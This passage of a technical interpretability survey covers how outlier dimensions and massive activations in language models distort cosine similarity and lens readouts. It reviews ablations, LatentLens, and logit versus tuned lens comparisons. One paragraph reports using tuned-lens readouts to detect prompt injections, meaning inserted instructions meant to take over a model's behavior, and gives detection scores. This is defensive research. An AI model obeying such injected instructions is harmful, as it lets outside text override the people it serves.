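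Averaging token vectors into one sentence vector also raises cosine similarity, because the tokens' differences partly cancel while what they share remains. In Parupudi's test, GPT-2's averaged sentence vectors had a mean cosine of 0.996. Given the cosine of 0.885 for single tokens, averaging 15 tokens with independent content would already give about 0.99.

One token's massive activation can also dominate the average of a sentence's hidden states. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which almost any two words, even random ones, had a cosine of about 1.000 because a single early token dominated the average. The study then excluded position zero. A value of 3,000 at the first token contributes 300 to the average over ten tokens and 150 over twenty, so that coordinate of the average mainly reflects the length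 of the text.

Centering alone tends to improve results slightly in current models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the similarity of words in models' hidden states with similarity derived from the models' answers in word-association tasks. The average peak $R^2$ was 0.691 with centered states and 0.665 with raw ones. The best layers were at a similar depth in both cases.

A stronger correction can remove meaning. *Whitening* gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between directions that standardization leaves in place. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), whitening lowered the match between word embeddings and human ratings on 28 semantic scales. The paper proposes that the correlations carry information because human judgments are correlated in similar ways. A correction therefore needs an outside test, such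 as human ratings, because an isotropic space is not a good goal in itself.

Extreme dimensions can also distort a comparison between methods even after centering. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict the average state of each vocabulary token layer by layer from a model's average attention pattern, and score the prediction by its centered cosine with the real states. In Qwen3-14B, neutralizing the rogue dimensions raised their method's score only from 0.816 to 0.826, but raised the score of a competing method based on word co-occurrence from 0.258 to 0.498. This cut the gap from 0.56 to 0.33. Part of the change comes from the prediction rather than the measure, because errors in these dimensions can grow from layer to layer. In two Llama models, the same step changed the scores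 by less than 0.02.

These studies support removing components and using ranks for current models with concentrated variance, and they support centering as a modest improvement. It is still unclear whether standardization is the best of the four methods, because none of these studies repeated the word-rating comparison that favored it.

### LatentLens

The simplest nearest-neighbour readout, *EmbeddingLens*, compares a hidden state with the model's input embeddings and returns the closest vocabulary tokens. These embeddings contain no context, and many tokens are only fragments of words.

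Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compare the state with other hidden states instead. They ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the states of individual tokens at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each token per layer. These are the *reference vectors* $r$. For a new state $h$, LatentLens ranks them by

$$\cos(h, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)})$$

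where $j$ is the description, $t$ the token in it and $\ell$ the layer. The output is the best-matching tokens together with their sentences. A patch of an image that shows a clock tower might return the word "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues applied this to vision-language models, which turn each patch of an image into a vector that takes the place of a word embedding. This vector, called a *visual token*, has no vocabulary entry of its own. The researchers counted a visual token as interpretable with a lens if GPT-5 judged that any of the lens's top five words related to the patch or to the rest of the image. GPT-5's judgments matched the human majority in 84% of 1,020 cases. Across 15 models, 68% of visual tokens counted as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

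LatentLens and EmbeddingLens both use cosine similarity, so the difference between them comes from the references they compare against. Part of it may come from the choice of text, since image descriptions are full of colors and objects, while a model's vocabulary also includes code fragments and pieces of words in many scripts. Two checks limit this concern. LatentLens scored about 12% when the network that converts image patches into vectors had trained for only 100 steps, compared with 71% at the end of training. It also scored 34 points lower on a model trained only to locate objects at the top or bottom of an image than on the standard captioning model.

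The judge received only ranked words, without probabilities, so flattening cannot explain the logit lens's low score. Redirection or representational drift could contribute. The logit lens also tends to predict what comes next. On an image of the word "couch", it returned "potato", a sensible continuation but a poor description of the patch.

Krojer and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on visual tokens from 2,000 images, for four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The table gives the percentage of interpretable tokens, averaged across layers.

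| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo 7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

In the OLMo model, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens in the early layers but fell 31 to 44 points below it at layers 24 to 31. This drop is surprising because representational drift should matter least in those layers, and because a tuned lens starts as a logit lens and is penalized in training for large departures from it. The other three pairs could not have shown a similar drop, because their logit lens scores stayed low even in the late layers.

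The training target may partly explain the collapse. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which at an image patch is a guess at the next token, and the vision-language training scored only the caption. The lens could therefore match that output better while describing the patch less accurately. This makes the collapse weak evidence about how tuned lenses perform on ordinary text.

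### Whether nearest-neighbor lenses need centering

Krojer and colleagues compute the cosine on the stored states without subtracting a mean or rescaling coordinates. They looked for rogue dimensions and found no systematic evidence of them. In each of nine models, they took the visual token with the longest vector and plotted its coordinates. The values formed a bell curve, so the length came from all coordinates, not just a few. This check covers only one visual token per model and none of the text states used as references.

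The cosine values are more reassuring, because they suggest that the visual and text states do not share one dominant coordinate. At layer 16, in models with two clear groups of visual tokens, the best matches clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. If the states shared such a coordinate, as tokens do in XLNet, even unrelated pairs would score near 1.

A shared offset could still affect which layer supplies the match. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input resemble text states from the middle layers more than those from the early layers. In one Qwen2 model, the closest text states came from layer 16 whatever the layer of the visual token. They attribute this to the image encoder, which has already done work that the language model does for text in its first layers. But each layer has its own average state, and a layer whose average lies closer to the visual tokens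 has an advantage in every comparison. Subtracting each layer's mean before the search would test whether this advantage affects the result. An offset would affect the judge's scores less, because it would not by itself make the returned words fit the image.

The lens is more likely to fail on text states than on visual tokens. If the model adds no start token, the first word of every reference description has massive activations. The vectors for these first words rarely match a visual token whose norm is spread over thousands of coordinates. But a text state with the same massive activations would have a cosine near 1 with all of them, and the lens would return an almost arbitrary list of first words. Leaving first tokens out of the reference set would only partly solve this, because in some models periods and other delimiters have the same activations.

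*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) extends LatentLens from images to speech tokens, ranking words by cosine similarity. It also uses a logit lens and trained linear classifiers. The classifiers are a useful check because they can learn to give extreme coordinates little weight. If a classifier recovers a word that the nearest-neighbor search misses, the state contains the word, and the similarity measure or the choice of references caused the miss.

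## Ablation experiments on the extreme dimensions

Ablation experiments test whether a model uses the extreme coordinates that corrections for cosine similarity shrink or remove as noise. Most models depend on at least some of their extreme values. Later layers rely on massive activations as constants, and outlier dimensions in the last layer usually raise the scores of common words.

### Two dimensions in BERT

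BERT, which learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides, ends each layer with a LayerNorm. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched these LayerNorms for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. They disabled a coordinate by setting its gain and bias to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters.

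Disabling both raised BERT's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. RoBERTa, a close relative, suffered more. Its loss went from 1.99 to 7.85, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 14% to 0.04%. In a sentence about *Ghostbusters*, the damaged model filled the gap in "comedy, [...], and horror" with "dinner" instead of "action". Size alone did not explain the harm, because zeroing the same number of parameters at the places with the largest biases raised BERT's loss only to 3.42. GPT-2 was sturdier. One dimension cost it 0.2 in loss, though disabling six together multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between.)

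BERT can learn to perform nearly as well without these two coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both after fine-tuning on a task, scores fell by 9 to 44 points, but when they disabled them before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 3. The trained network therefore relies on the two coordinates, although the rest of the network can learn to supply most of what they contribute.

Disabling the extreme dimensions in the last layer alone did almost no harm, which fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the dominant dimensions of the last layer barely affect the output of GPT-2 or XLNet. Most of the damage must come from what later layers do with the altered state. In BERT, that includes rescaling, because LayerNorm acts on the running sum itself. Deleting a large coordinate in one layer therefore enlarges all the others at the next normalization. The experiment does not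 separate this rescaling from the loss of the coordinate's value.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the ablation and found that the size of the two coordinates in a token's hidden state correlates with how common that token was in the training data. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also does the most damage. In a sample sentence, removing both coordinates erased the vertical stripes from the attention maps of layer 10. These stripes appear when many tokens attend to the same one, often a special token or a punctuation mark, similar to attention sinks in newer models.

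To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained small BERT models on altered text. With ordinary word frequencies, removing the most influential dimension cut accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 79.6% to 66.9%. In a model trained on text with many common words replaced by rare ones, removing the most influential dimension lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. That model started at a lower accuracy, 76.8%, which may explain the smaller drop. The researchers also found a milder version of the effect in an image model, which processes no words, so word frequency cannot be the only cause.

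### Zeros and averages for massive activations

A massive activation occupies a single coordinate at a single token, so ablating it changes far fewer numbers than ablating a whole dimension. Sun and colleagues (2024) changed the hidden state of Llama 2 once, at the layer where the massive activations first appear, and then let the model run normally. In the 7B model, this meant changing at most four numbers. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. In the 13B model, the same ablation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

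Sun and colleagues then replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 sequences. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 in the 7B model and 4.88 in the 13B model. They conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the text. The replacement changes the activations little, since the largest value varies by only about 6% between sequences, so the result shows that the model does not need this small variation. The evidence that it needs the constant comes from the zeroing experiment.

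The damage from zeroing varies greatly between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated both tests with each model's usual start token in place. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of the models it tested.

| Model | Unaltered | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
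| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break under ablation. Models whose massive activations jump early, stay level and drop late tend to degrade most, but Gemma 7B is an exception. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, which supports the earlier guess that its modest peak of 30 to 40 does not come from the choice of recorded tokens.

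Removing the cause of a massive activation does similar damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced these activations to single entries in an early feed-forward block's output matrix. In the first Llama 7B, zeroing one such *super weight* shrank the massive activation by 75% and cut average accuracy from 70% to 35%. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. The super weights of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B write to coordinates 2533, 4743 and 2070, which all carry massive activations.

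When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the massive activation, they recovered only 42% of the lost accuracy. A weight acts on every token, so the rest of the loss presumably comes from smaller changes at tokens without massive activations.

A weight's size is a poor guide to whether it matters. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that five models collapsed when their published super weights were zeroed, while zeroing weights chosen by magnitude alone in five other models had no measurable effect. The second five models may still have super weights that a search by magnitude misses. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M cut its accuracy from 41% to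 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it near 41%.

A coordinate that is large at every token can be just as vital. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one in LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. This coordinate is up to five times the size of the next largest, and removing it makes the model repeat the same tokens whatever the prompt. Removing the largest coordinate of Llama 3.1 8B only slightly lowered its score on a small set of math problems. In that model, the top five coordinates are similar in size, and which one is largest changes from layer to layer.

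### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

The ablations so far mostly changed states that later layers still had to process. Macocco and colleagues studied outlier dimensions in the last layer, where only the prediction step remains. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had it predict the start of the next word. They counted a dimension as an outlier only if its median value was among the most extreme 1% in the layer, so an outlier dimension must be extreme in about half of the passages or more.

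This rule can select at most about 2% of the coordinates. In Pythia 12B, it selected 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 (0.7%), which must hold at least a third of all the extreme values.

Macocco and colleagues then ran two opposite ablations. One set the outlier dimensions to zero, and the other set everything else to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy (%): full / without / only | Distinct predicted tokens: full / without / only |
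|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 / 34.3 / 4.7 | 7,504 / 11,116 / 195 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 / 41.9 / 1.7 | 6,334 / 7,098 / 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 / 41.8 / 1.2 | 8,034 / 12,030 / 150 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 / 41.0 / 7.4 | 8,317 / 13,320 / 655 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9 / 32.2 / 1.3 | 8,171 / 11,233 / 710 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 / 42.5 / 0.0 | 7,911 / 9,026 / 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4 / 48.0 / 0.1 | 8,229 / 8,539 / 79 |
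| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 / 30.2 / 0.0 | 8,029 / 1,821 / 96 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowers accuracy by 5 to 18 points and makes the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changes accuracy by more than 0.1%, but this is a weak control because random dimensions also have smaller values. OPT and Gemma provide a better control. Their outlier dimensions are the most extreme, at 29 and 17 standard deviations above the mean, yet removing them barely affects accuracy. A large value in the last layer therefore does not guarantee a large effect on the output.

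With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. Llama 3 8B mostly predicted "in", a comma, an opening parenthesis or "and". "The" and "a" alone are the right answer 7.5% of the time, which helps explain why a few dozen coordinates can reach an accuracy of several percent. Mistral's most common predictions fit this explanation less well, since they include "two" and "large".

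#### Thirty-six dimensions against 5,084

A logit is a sum over coordinates, so Macocco and colleagues could split it into a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest:

$$z_v = \sum_{i \in O} c_i W_{v,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i W_{v,i}$$

Here $c$ is the last hidden state and $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. When Pythia predicts one of its favored tokens, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute around 5 to that token's logit, about as much as the other 5,084 dimensions together.

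Pythia's outlier dimensions favor "the" even where "the" is not a plausible next word. In passages where Pythia predicts "States", correctly or not, these dimensions still add about 5 logits to "the" and only a little to "States". Pythia predicts "States" because the other dimensions favor it over "the" by a larger margin. The outlier dimensions thus supply a nearly constant preference for common words, or *frequency prior*, which the rest of the state has to outweigh whenever a rarer word fits better.

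Pythia developed its prior toward common words early in training. After 500 of its 143,000 training steps, it had a single outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the" and "that" too often. A sizable group of outlier dimensions appeared at around step 3,000, and removing them became gradually more harmful as training continued. Macocco and colleagues suggest that moving the prior into these dimensions leaves the other dimensions free to respond to context.

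#### Before or after the final normalization

Macocco and colleagues do not state whether they zeroed the coordinates before or after the final normalization, but two details suggest they did so after. Their formula multiplies the hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix. They also name the final normalization's gain and bias as sources of the outliers, and these could not affect a state recorded before that step.

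Zeroing a coordinate after the normalization has the same effect as zeroing one column of the unembedding matrix. Like Timkey and van Schijndel's test, it removes redirection but not flattening. Zeroing the same coordinates before the normalization would also have enlarged all the others, so the drop in accuracy could have been different.

The order of steps also affects the finding that most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. If the earlier states were unnormalized, as is usual, some of the difference between layers comes from the final gain and bias rather than from new computation. In Pythia, 16 of the 36 outlier dimensions have an unusually large gain and 20 have an unusually large bias. In Llama 3 8B, the outliers appear to come from the last feed-forward block alone. A logit lens applies the final gain and bias at every layer, so at a middle layer it includes their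 contribution to the frequency prior but misses that of the last feed-forward block.

#### The three exceptions

In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the logits add up to nearly zero. Keeping only those dimensions makes OPT predict "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, probably because the model gives a default answer when almost no signal remains. Macocco and colleagues suspect that these dimensions have a different function, perhaps one like that of massive activations. This is plausible because OPT and Gemma are also the only two models where the last layer does not have many more outlier dimensions than earlier layers. Earlier blocks may use the dimensions, which then remain in the last layer. The dimensions could also lower the model's confidence by enlarging the denominator of the final normalization, an effect that an ablation after that step would not detect.

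StableLM is a different kind of exception. Its outlier dimensions matter a great deal, but removing them makes its predictions less varied, reducing the number of distinct predicted tokens from 8,029 to 1,821. Together, these dimensions seem to suppress common words.

### The conflict over word frequency

Removing outlier dimensions from the last layer makes most models predict common words less often, the opposite of what happens in BERT. When Puccetti and colleagues removed BERT's outliers and tested it on masked words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, it predicted common words more often and rare words less often. RoBERTa behaved similarly. When Macocco and colleagues removed Pythia's outliers, it predicted common words less often. The slope relating a word's predicted frequency to its real frequency, on logarithmic scales, fell from 1.35 to 0.74. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted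 frequency is proportional to the real one.

Macocco and colleagues offer two possible reasons why their results differ from those of Puccetti and colleagues. First, BERT fills in gaps in a text, while their own models are decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding text. Second, the two papers define outliers differently. Puccetti and colleagues looked for unusual normalization parameters that recur across layers, and counted a dimension only if removing it did at least five times the usual damage to a task, so their outliers are harmful to remove by definition. Macocco and colleagues selected dimensions by their values in one layer, regardless of the effect of removing them.

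The place of the ablation is probably more important than either. Two other experiments fill in the missing combinations.

| | Ablation inside the network | Ablation at the output step |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | More common words (Puccetti) | More rare words (Kobayashi) |
| Decoders | More common words (Yu) | More rare words (Kobayashi; Macocco, for most models) |

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed the bias of the last LayerNorm before the output in BERT and GPT-2, and both models then gave more probability to rare words. Yu and colleagues instead ablated a super weight in an early layer of decoder models, and common words became two to five times as probable. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama 7B gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at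 9%.

A simple explanation fits all four cells. An ablation inside the network damages the model's use of context but leaves the output step intact. The output step favors common words, so the model predicts them more when it can't use the context well. An ablation at the output step removes part of that preference. StableLM is an exception, since removing its last-layer outliers increased its reliance on common words. The four experiments also removed different things: two dimensions throughout BERT, a bias vector, a single weight and a set of last-layer coordinates. A decisive test would zero the same coordinates of one model, first in every layer and then only at the output, and count the predicted words each time.

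With LayerNorm, when a state's content has nearly vanished, the bias determines how the readout ranks words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the ranking by this bias has a correlation of 0.78 with word frequency, so a badly flattened state should decode mostly to common words, which would reveal little about the text. The bias has less influence in larger versions of GPT-2. Removing it from GPT-2 Small raised the divergence between the model's average prediction and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83, while in the largest version the divergence rose only to 0.17.

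### From a damaged model to a distorted readout

Deleting last-layer outlier dimensions from a readout would move rarer, more specific words up the list, which may help a researcher find the topic of a passage. But in most models these dimensions contribute to the prediction, so the list would no longer show what the model was about to output. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the top word would be correct 32% of the time instead of 50%.

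Replacing a massive activation in Llama 2 7B with its mean hardly changes the hidden state. This keeps the model working, but it also means the final normalization still shrinks the content about a hundredfold, so the replacement is useless for the lens.

The effect of ordinary outlier dimensions in the middle of the network depends largely on the normalization gain. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that models apply very small gains to coordinates that are large at nearly every token, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. Such a coordinate adds almost nothing to the normalized state and mainly shrinks the other coordinates, which Qiu and colleagues argue is its purpose. A logit lens that applies the final gain instead may not suppress the large value, so comparing the layer's gain with the final gain would show where the layer's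 own normalization is the better choice.

None of these ablations of earlier layers directly tests a lens, because a lens skips the layers where the damage happens. Zeroing a massive activation in Llama 2 disrupts the attention sink, and every later layer then receives bad input. Zeroing the same activation could leave a lens's ranking unchanged if the unembedding matrix barely responds to it. In Gemma 3 12B, zeroing the massive activations raises perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52, but a middle-layer lens could still give a badly distorted ranking at the affected tokens, because it decodes the state with those values in place.

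The last layer is the exception because no block follows it. The logit lens and the model's output are the same calculation there, so Macocco and colleagues' ablation tests both at once. For any earlier layer, the equivalent experiment would change the extreme coordinates only in a copy of the hidden state, decode the original and the altered copy, and check which word list better matches something known independently, such as the model's final prediction or a word the passage clearly implies.

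## Comparisons of the logit lens with the tuned lens

The tuned lens applies a trained map to a copy of the hidden state and then decodes the result. It is the published method most similar to an experiment that alters only a copy of the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues built it because the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models.

### Failures in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

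In a May 2021 note added to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist reported that the logit lens was nearly useless on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an early open family of GPT-style models. According to a comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a post about how the model completes sentences containing two names, the lens gives extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. However, some layers of the larger GPT-Neo models are partly readable.

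The embeddings may explain some of this. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* gives the mean cosine similarity between token embeddings as above 0.9 in the smallest GPT-Neo and about 0.3 in GPT-2 Small. All the GPT-Neo embeddings share a large constant vector, and subtracting it makes the similarities look normal. GPT-Neo also uses its embedding matrix as its unembedding matrix. Write each token's row as $m + \delta_v$, where $m$ is the shared vector. If the lens decodes the bare embedding of token $x$, and we ignore normalization, the logit of token $v$ is

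$$(m + \delta_x)\cdot(m + \delta_v) = \big(m\cdot m + \delta_x\cdot m\big) + m\cdot\delta_v + \delta_x\cdot\delta_v$$

The part in parentheses is the same for every $v$, so it has no effect. The term $m\cdot\delta_v$ favors the same tokens whatever the input, and it dominates when $m$ has a large norm. This is redirection, but a search for outlier dimensions might miss it because $m$ can spread over many coordinates.

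The logit lens has a different problem with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of both models, its top prediction is often the input token. Extreme coordinates are an unlikely cause. They would either redirect the readout toward the same words at unrelated positions or flatten it, lowering the probabilities. Instead, the top word changes with the input, and in BLOOM it often has a very high probability. A simpler explanation is that the states still contain the input embedding, which the lens decodes as the input token because these models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

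GPT-2 has massive activations and outlier dimensions, yet its logit lens is one of the most readable. This is another reason not to attribute every logit lens failure to extreme values.

nostalgebraist's partial repair keeps the last transformer layer in the readout:

$$W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $F_L$ is the update that the last layer computes when given an earlier state. According to the 2021 note, a variant decoder helps dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues viewed the repaired lens less favorably because it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

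The repair could also remove massive activations, but only where the last layer cancels them. It might therefore help at the sink tokens of Llama 3 8B, but it should help less in Llama 2 7B, where most of the cancellation seems to happen one layer earlier.

### Readout bias in bits

A lens can be wrong about individual tokens and still be right on average. Belrose and colleagues call a lens *biased* if it gives some vocabulary items more or less probability, averaged over a whole dataset, than the model's final output does. Let $p(v)$ be the average probability that the model gives token $v$, and $q_\ell(v)$ the average probability from the lens at layer $\ell$. The bias is

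$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the last layer is kept. For comparison, Pythia 160M's final output has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times as large. Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased sequence of readouts can't represent a rational observer's changing beliefs, because anyone who knew the bias could predict the next change and bet on it.

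A bias of 4 to 5 bits is about what an uninformative readout would have. A readout that gives all 50,257 tokens equal probability has a bias of 15.6 bits minus the entropy of $p$. If that entropy is roughly 10 to 11 bits for ordinary text (an assumption, not a figure from the paper), the bias is about 5 bits. The measure therefore can't distinguish a lens that spreads probability almost evenly across tokens from one that confidently favors the wrong words.

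It can, however, show that massive activations are not the main cause. Suppose the lens is unbiased over all positions except a fraction $\epsilon$. Then $q_\ell(v)$ is at least $(1-\epsilon)\,p(v)$ for every token, so

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) \le -\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

Distorting one token in 2,048 can add at most 0.0007 bits of bias, and distorting one in 20 can add at most 0.07 bits. A bias of 4 bits would require distortion at no fewer than 94% of positions, so GPT-Neo's bias must come from something present at nearly every token, such as a shared offset, ordinary outlier dimensions or representational drift.

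### Building the tuned lens

The logit lens replaces all later updates with zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because the later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero. Their first change therefore adds a learned offset for each layer:

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

The second change to the logit lens is a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which accounts for features that different layers represent in different directions. Adding it gives the full tuned lens, $W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$.

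Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ to minimize the average divergence $D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}})$ between the model's output and the lens's output, while the model stays fixed. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next word, training does not push the lens toward answers that the model does not reach.

Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues used 2,048-token chunks of text and could train the lenses for every layer in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They kept the model's unembedding matrix because learning a new one for each layer took more training and often gave worse results.

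The two learned parts can correct different distortions.

| Distortion | Learned offset | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The same large value at nearly every token | Cancels it | Can shrink it |
| A large value that varies between tokens | Cancels only its average | Shrinks that coordinate at every token |
| A massive activation at a few tokens | Can't help without harming other tokens | Removes it only by deleting that coordinate everywhere |
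| A constant that later layers would add | Supplies it | Little help |
| Information stored in other directions | No help | Translates it, if the change is linear |

A massive activation is difficult because the map is the same at every position. With $h = a\,e_j + r$, the tuned lens computes

$$A h + c = a\,A_{:,j} + A r + c$$

where $A_{:,j}$ is column $j$ of the matrix. In the Llama 2 7B example, $a$ is 2,557 at an affected token. An offset of −2,557 would cancel it there but put −2,557 on every other token. Setting column $j$ to zero would work at the affected token, but would also delete whatever coordinate $j$ holds at all the others.

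Deleting the column would do little harm in this model, because the two massive coordinates have ordinary values at most tokens and the lens would still have the other 4,094. But training puts little pressure on the lens to delete them. The diagonal entries start at 1 and would have to fall to about 0.01 before the content was as long as the massive part. Halving them would still leave the massive part about 58 times as long as the content. Affected tokens also make up a tiny part of the training loss, and weight decay pulls the map toward the identity.

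Training could also improve the lens's score without recovering any content. Entries of about 0.02 elsewhere in column $j$ would turn the massive activation into a fixed pattern, which could match the model's average prediction after a sink token. The words the lens produces at those tokens would look sensible but be nearly the same in every prompt. Checking the relevant columns of a trained Llama 2 lens would show whether this happens.

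### Results on the original models

Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses on 16.4 million tokens per model. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much lower bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM 560M, it had lower perplexity whether or not both lenses kept the last transformer layer, which is nostalgebraist's repair. The tuned lens's learned map therefore corrects something that keeping the last layer does not.

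*Darkness Visible* (2026) later measured the gain by comparing how often each lens's top prediction was correct across 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |

The tuned lens is three times as accurate as the logit lens at layer 0 but only a third more accurate at layer 8, and the two lenses agree at the last layer. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly at first and then quickly. In this model, a researcher using the logit lens would underestimate the accuracy of the early layers but still see roughly when the prediction forms.

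A lens can match the model's output while relying on features that the model ignores. To check whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most influence it, replaced the hidden state's component along each one with its average, and ran the rest of the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model. In Pythia 160M, they altered the directions most important to each lens and compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. These changes were more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

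The first of these tests can't detect a constant outlier. Replacing a constant with its average changes almost nothing, as with the massive activations of Llama 2, so a coordinate could shrink or redirect every readout and still appear to have no influence.

The benefit of the tuned lens in applications varies. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, which are inserted instructions meant to take over a model's behavior. With one standard outlier detector on Pythia 12B, the tuned lens scored 1.00 and the logit lens 0.61 on a set of yes-or-no questions, where 0.5 is chance. On a harder science set, the tuned lens scored 0.81 and the logit lens 0.80, and on another science set the logit lens scored higher, 0.70 to 0.64. A method that used the middle layer's hidden states without any lens also performed consistently well.

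The layer after which the top answer stops changing should come later for examples that the model learned later in training. The tuned lens showed this correlation on all 11 tasks, and it was stronger than with the logit lens on 8. On one task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher using the logit lens would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

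### Common words in the early layers

The two lenses produce conflicting readouts of the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied both to random excerpts from Wikipedia. With the tuned lens, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most early guesses were tokens outside the thousand most common, and common tokens received far too little probability.

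The logit lens underpredicts common words, which is consistent with the behavior of the last-layer outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues studied. Most of those dimensions are not yet extreme in the middle layers, so some of this bias may come from extreme coordinates being missing rather than present.

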